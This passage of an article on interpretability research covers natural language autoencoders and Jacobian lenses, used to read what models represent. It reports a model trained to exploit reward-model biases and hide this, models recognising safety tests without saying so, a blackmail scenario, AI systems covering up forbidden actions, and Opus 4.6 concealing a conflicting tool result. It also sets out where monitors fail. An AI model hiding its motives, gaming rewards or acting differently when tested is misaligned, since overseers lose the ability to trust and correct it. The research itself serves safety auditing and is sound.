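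A fault in an early version of Opus 4.6 is better evidence of that. The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The NLA produced these descriptions without anyone having to think of "a user whose first language is really Russian" in advance, which training a probe would have required.

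Editing a description can also test whether it captures something the model uses. The researchers gave Opus the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally rhymes with "rabbit". They changed the rabbits in the NLA's description to mice, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

steering direction = R(edited description) − R(original description)

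With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus, but the same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had found the planning.

In the rabbit experiment, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so steering might simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. Steering with a random vector had less effect. However, the original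 tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The researchers also tested whether NLAs could help an AI agent investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models.

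Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAE latents pointed to individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not to the general idea of a reward model's biases. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, and didn't help them find significantly more of these behaviours.

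This is an improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation and had also learned about the Oxford study. It could have recognised a chocolate recipe and supplied the rest from memory. However, an NLA that came from the same model and was trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the answer did depend on the activations. An auditor could get a useful lead from either the activations or the verbalizer's own knowledge, but only the activations would show what the model represented while it was writing the recipe.

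### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. The researchers used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

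These percentages depend heavily on the counting method. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. If each description had a one in 1,000 chance of falsely referring to an evaluation, this method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than one in 1,000 in those conversations, but they could be more common in text that resembles a benchmark.

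Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. Steering the model towards recognising a test raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered it. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven tried, though several differences were too small to mean much.

The NLA also missed clear cases. In a simulated scenario that gave Opus a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the NLA's descriptions did. Sampling only 50 tokens explains part of this difference, but even descriptions taken right next to a mention in the reasoning did not include a test. A description that doesn't mention something is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

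### Invented details and private codes

To measure how often NLAs invent things, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the original text from the Opus NLA's descriptions and check them. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. For example, the description of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the text.

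True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge individual claims. Removing a false claim that was relevant to the text did more damage than removing an unrelated false one, which would be expected if invented details can help the reconstructor, as the mention of King Sejong does in the example above.

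All of these checks compare a description with the text the model was reading, which doesn't work for a claim such as "the model suspects a trick." Repetition doesn't confirm such a claim either, because a verbalizer could make the same mistake at ten tokens in a row. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

Another problem is that the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, with wording that reproduces activations well but means nothing to a person, or means something else. In some early runs without the first training stage, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To look for subtler codes in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The share of variance explained dropped only slightly, and the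 drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions or removing contradictions caused a larger drop, but those changes also remove information.

The tests are good evidence against codes based on exact wording or order, but they would be less likely to detect a code based on meaning. If "a white jacket" had come to stand for informal writing, a paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a white jacket, and the reconstructor could still decode it. Such a code is plausible, since Gemma used "lack" for a kind of brevity. A better test would be to replace false details with equally plausible ones, such as a blue coat, and see whether the reconstruction gets worse.

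### Features without a word

Unlike a labelled list, an NLA can combine several conditions in one description, such as "a non-native speaker whose first language is Russian". Its descriptions also don't depend on a fixed set of latents, which could differ with another training seed. The verbalizer might also read information that isn't stored along straight lines, which linear probes can miss.

The lack of a single word is only a small obstacle by itself, because a phrase such as "about 40 characters into this line" is clear enough. But the phrase leaves out the curve and the rotation that Haiku uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently show the geometry of a representation or the procedure that uses it.

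Some features may be hard to describe even at length, as AlphaZero's chess plans were. An NLA can leave such a feature out, describe the nearest human idea instead, or develop wording that only the reconstructor can decode. In the first two cases, the description would be incomplete or inaccurate but might not look wrong. The researchers also say a model might be unable to put some of its information into words at all. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

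The NLAs' reconstructions kept improving with more training, so part of the 20% to 40% of variance they didn't explain may be something they had not yet learned, rather than something English can't express.

The familiar concepts in the descriptions are also weak evidence that the model shares them. Claude wrote the first training descriptions, following instructions that suggested looking for things like grammar, genre and tone, and the style penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from those descriptions. An NLA would probably use much the same vocabulary to describe a model with very unfamiliar categories.

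### Reading activations as single tokens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to study neurons, is a simpler way to turn activations into words. It builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the conversion of an activation into a score for every token, to an earlier layer. That works poorly in early layers because the model changes how it represents information along the way. The J-lens corrects for these changes:

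J = average of (change in a final activation / small change in the earlier activation)

token scores = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here h is the earlier activation, norm rescales the result, W is the grid of numbers the model uses to score tokens, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the average over 1,000 prompts, including effects on the current and later tokens.

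Averaging over contexts separates an activation's general effect on what the model writes from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along one direction changes the score for "Russian" by 2, 1 and 3 in three contexts, averaging 2. A small push along another direction changes the score for "bridge" by 3, −3 and 0, averaging 0. Only the first direction would show up clearly in the lens.

The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. On a model trained to exploit reward models' biases, it showed "reward" and "bias".

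The J-lens has only one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept that needs several tokens is harder to show. "A Russian speaker writing in English" might appear as "Russian", "English" and "speaker", but so might "an English speaker learning Russian". A concept with no name would appear only as the tokens it tends to promote. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer words and phrases, but they found that most of a model's features lie outside the part of activation space that the lens describes well. However, the lens's output can't include details invented to fill out a sentence, such as a white jacket, because the lens applies one fixed calculation to each activation and returns a ranked list of tokens.

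An October 2026 extension, the J++ lens, makes the list cleaner. In that month's *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. They group similar activations, calculate a separate average for each group, and combine the averages with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. They also change how they calculate the effects and filter out spurious tokens. The J++ lens was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but its output is still a ranking of tokens, so the difficulty with longer concepts remains.

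Neither lens shows how a model gets from one idea to the next. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests thinking of a model's computation as a network in which simple operations combine concepts into more refined ones. In those terms, a lens can name some of the concepts but doesn't identify the operations.

### Two teams change their priorities

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, before Anthropic published its work on NLAs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team wants to choose problems that suit its strengths and measure progress with experiments. Lewis Smith, whose essay questioned the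 strong feature hypothesis, is a co-author.

Their main reason is that they think the practical approach has already proved more promising. For example, Nanda (2025) says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering was more effective than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on making Sonnet 4.5 less likely to treat a safety test as a test.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now focuses more on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Safety work has also become more urgent, because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators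 need to know why. And written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out the steps.

Lindsey considers translating activations into text tractable, and Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for doing this. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The errors NLAs make help explain why, and so does the compute they need. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

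These decisions are evidence that complete decomposition is hard and that experienced researchers expect other work to produce useful results sooner. They don't show that it is impossible, since a team that expected to succeed in ten years could reasonably make the same choice if it needed better monitors next year. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for continuing the original project because researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how parts of models work, and because understanding a mechanism makes it easier to tell what the model is really doing.

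Opus 4.6's answer to an arithmetic problem illustrates that last point. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and they also referred to deception. To check, the researchers traced how the model's features influenced its answer. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91, already active before the tool call, had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. This check required identifying those two features, but not a complete list of the model's features.
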